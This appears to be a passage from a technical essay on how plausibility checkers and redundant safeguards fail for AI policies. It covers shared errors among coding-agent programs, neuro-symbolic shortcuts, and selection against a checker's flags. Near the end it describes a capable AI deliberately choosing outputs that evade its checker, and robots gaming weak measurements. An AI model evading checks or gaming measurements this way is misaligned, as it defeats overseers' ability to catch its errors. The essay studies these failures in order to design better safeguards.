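AI coding agents show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents running models from several companies, then ran a million inputs through the 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that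 passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' models.

Voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. A single very bad program accounted for more than half of all individual failures, and two better ones could outvote it. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, because two programs with the same mistake outvote a correct third. A developer therefore can't assume that a checker is independent of a policy just because the checker's rules came from a different company's language model.

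### How shared errors change the miss rate

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats both a system and its safeguard. Let *c* be the share of the policy's errors that have such a cause, and *d* the share of the remaining errors that the checker catches. The share of errors that get through is

*m* = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)

Suppose 10% of a policy's errors come from a shared sensor fault that the checker never catches, and the checker catches 95% of the rest. Then *m* = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145, so 14.5% of errors get through, compared with 5% if the checker caught 95% of all errors. If the policy errs once in 10,000 decisions, an undetected error occurs about once in 69,000 decisions instead of once in 200,000.

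| Errors with a shared cause | Errors that get through if the checker catches 95% of the rest | If it catches 99% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 30.7% |

With no shared errors, raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the misses. With 10% shared errors, the same improvement removes only a quarter of them. Halving the shared errors without changing the rules would do slightly more, letting 9.75% of errors through.

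Tests with artificial errors miss this problem if the tester inserts the errors after the sensing stage, as Gilpin did by altering labels in recorded driving scenes. In the example, such a test would give a detection rate of 95%, when the true rate is 85.5%. Measuring the fraction of errors with a shared cause requires real errors, and a good policy produces few. If an engineer examines 30 real errors and finds none with a shared cause, the true fraction could still be almost 10% at the 95% confidence level.

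Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no feasible amount of testing can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such software needs. They also consider the other arguments for independence too weak to justify the assumption.

### Right actions from wrong symbols

Some systems combine a network with written rules during training. The network turns an image into symbols, the rules turn the symbols into an answer, and training corrects only the answer. The network can then learn a reasoning shortcut, where it satisfies the rules but gives the symbols the wrong meaning.

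Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain this with a driving rule:

Pedestrian ∨ RedLight → Stop

The training data contains images and the correct action for each, but nobody has marked the pedestrians or the lights. Suppose the network learns to report a red light whenever it detects either one:

| Scene | Correct symbols | Symbols the network reports | Action |
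|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian, green light | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| red light, empty crossing | red light | red light | stop |
| pedestrian and red light | both | red light | stop |
| green light, empty crossing | neither | neither | go |

The car does the right thing in all four cases, so its accuracy does not reveal the confusion. The confusion becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the network with another rule, such as one that lets a vehicle in an emergency pass a red light if no pedestrian is in the way. If the network reports a pedestrian as a red light, the rule is applied as if no pedestrian were there, and the vehicle drives on.

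A plausibility checker that compares the network's symbols with the car's action flags nothing in the original setting, because stopping at a red light makes sense. Formal proofs have the same weakness. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is present, but the proof would not guarantee that the car stops for people on the road if the network never uses that symbol for them.

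In an even simpler case, a network can satisfy a rule without learning anything. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that receives three images of handwritten digits. Training requires only that the first two digits it predicts add up to the third. If the images show 3, 5 and 8, the network can label all three as zero, because 0 + 0 = 0. The same answer works for every other set of images.

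Providing the true sum rules out this solution, but a network can still classify a 3 and a 5 as two 4s. With enough variety in the examples, the sums determine the digits, provided the network classifies each image separately and gives all images of a digit the same label. For example, two images of zero sum to 0, so both must be labeled 0, and an image of 7 paired with a zero must then be labeled 7.

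Under other rules, correct answers never establish that the symbols are correct. Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, give the example of a program that tests whether two handwritten bits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always gets the right answer from the wrong symbols. They conclude that training on answers alone cannot, in general, guarantee correct symbols, whatever the network or the amount of data.

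Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) found such errors in a trained network in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. The network described the edge, shape and texture of leaves in photographs, and a decision tree used the description to name the plant. The name was right every time, but people judged the network's description wrong in 58.8% of cases for edge and 60.0% for shape. They disagreed with one another so much about texture that the result means little.

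The sample contained only leaves that the trained network named correctly and a general-purpose model, Gemini, did not, so these percentages don't show how often the network was wrong overall. Photographs can also mislead people. One folded leaf looked oblong, although its species has elliptical leaves.

In an example from the same paper, incomplete rules taught a network to output a false fact. The task was to work out family relationships from a text, but the program's rules could not derive the right answer from the true facts. The network output that Benjamin was the son of Timothy, which was false but led the program to the right answer.

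### Training on the checker's verdicts

Suppose a developer penalises a vision network during training whenever a plausibility checker flags one of its reports. The network mistakes a shadow for a mailbox crossing the street, and the checker flags the mailbox. The penalty makes the network less likely to report a mailbox, but it could avoid the penalty by reporting either a shadow or a dog. A correct label would push the network towards "shadow". Without one, the checker would accept both the right answer and the more believable mistake, and developers would most want to use a checker for training on images without labels.

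The checker's false alarms also do damage. A network penalised for correctly reporting an alpaca could learn to report a dog instead, much as the other network learned to misreport Benjamin's father.

Selection has the same effect even if the verdicts never enter the training. Imagine that a developer has two policies and keeps the one with fewer flags:

| | Errors per million decisions | Flagged | Undetected |
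|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Policy B | 200 | 5 | 195 |

Ignoring false alarms, the developer chooses to use policy B, which makes twice as many errors as policy A. With the same rules, the checker caught 90% of policy A's errors but catches only 2.5% of policy B's.

Knight and Leveson suspected that ordinary debugging has a similar effect, because testing removes individual faults more easily than faults shared between programs. They offered this as one explanation for why about half the faults in their experiment involved two or more programs. The UCLA study slightly supports this idea. Identical faults made up 2 of the 82 found before acceptance and 2 of the 11 found afterwards, though these numbers are too small to settle the question.

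Some harmful actions would pass the checker even if the policy had never been trained against it. If a care robot brings a patient the wrong medicine, for example, each step is physically ordinary, so the checker would detect nothing implausible.

A capable AI system might also evade a checker deliberately by predicting which outputs will pass and choosing among them. Written rules are easy for engineers to inspect, but that also makes their verdicts easier to predict. A miss rate measured on accidental errors gives no upper limit on the miss rate here, because the system would select errors the checker misses.

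Avizienis argued that N-version programming protects against deliberately planted faults because it is hard to hide the same fault in a majority of separately written programs. That protection does not extend to a policy that adapts to its checker, because the policy only has to keep its outputs within what the checker accepts, which it can do without altering the checker.

### Remedies and their limits

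The most direct remedy for shared errors is to give the checker its own sensors. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes giving an aircraft several instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles. A car's checker could similarly use lidar to test whether something solid is where the camera shows only a shadow. If this removed four-fifths of the shared errors in the earlier example, the share of errors getting through would fall from 14.5% to 6.9%. Lidar could also expose the confusion between pedestrians and red lights, because it would detect a person-sized object in the road that the network had not reported.

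But lidar readings also need grounding, and the checker may use a second neural network for that. If both networks were trained on similar streets, both could fail on an unfamiliar object. Kimbrell and colleagues' driving logic gets its facts from vision networks, so its written rules do not protect it from those networks' mistakes.

Taking another picture with the same camera is cheaper but less dependable. Littlewood and colleagues report an experiment in which some of Knight and Leveson's programs were rerun with slightly different inputs after a failure. The chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Similarly, a second picture may avoid a brief reflection, but it will not help with mud on the lens.

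Keeping the checker out of training prevents the policy from learning to satisfy it. Developers can still use the checker's rules to block outputs at runtime. Marra and colleagues distinguish such blocking from a training penalty, which only encourages compliance and lets the network trade it against other goals. The separation is hard to maintain because developers will look at the flags, revise the policy and keep the version with fewer of them, which again selects for policies that satisfy the checker. They could reserve some rules for a final test. If flags from the familiar rules fell sharply while flags from the reserved rules did not, the policy would probably have learned the familiar rules rather than become more accurate. After acting on that result, the developers would need new reserved rules.

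Direct supervision of the symbols helps prevent shortcuts. If people label the pedestrians and red lights in the training images, training can correct a network that confuses the two. Labeling every relevant object is expensive, and Marconato and colleagues consider finding an effective substitute an open problem. Another model can supply the labels, but the network may then learn that model's mistakes, including any that the checker also makes.

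Training on a second task can sometimes help a network tell two concepts apart. In the driving example, a developer could add emergency scenes in which the vehicle must stop for a pedestrian but may pass a red light. The correct actions now differ, so a network that treats pedestrians and red lights alike will make mistakes in training. This resolves one confusion the developer already knew about. Other symbols may still have the wrong meaning, and even correctly trained symbols can be wrong when the camera is dirty or the scene is unfamiliar.

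A checker can also measure physical results instead of relying on the policy's reports. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that has to wash a cup and can complete the movements successfully without getting it clean. A checker that receives only the reports "cup under the tap" and "cup on the rack" would accept the job, while a sensor that detects residue could reject it. It is harder for a policy to pass a physical measurement with a false report, because the cup itself has to change.

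Training can also teach a policy to exploit a poor measurement. If a camera confirms delivery when the cup appears in front of a shelf, a robot trained on that signal could learn to hold the cup there without putting it down. A scale under the shelf would be a better test. For the care robot, however, a scale could confirm only that a bottle had arrived. To detect the wrong medicine, the checker would have to compare the label with the prescription before the patient took any.
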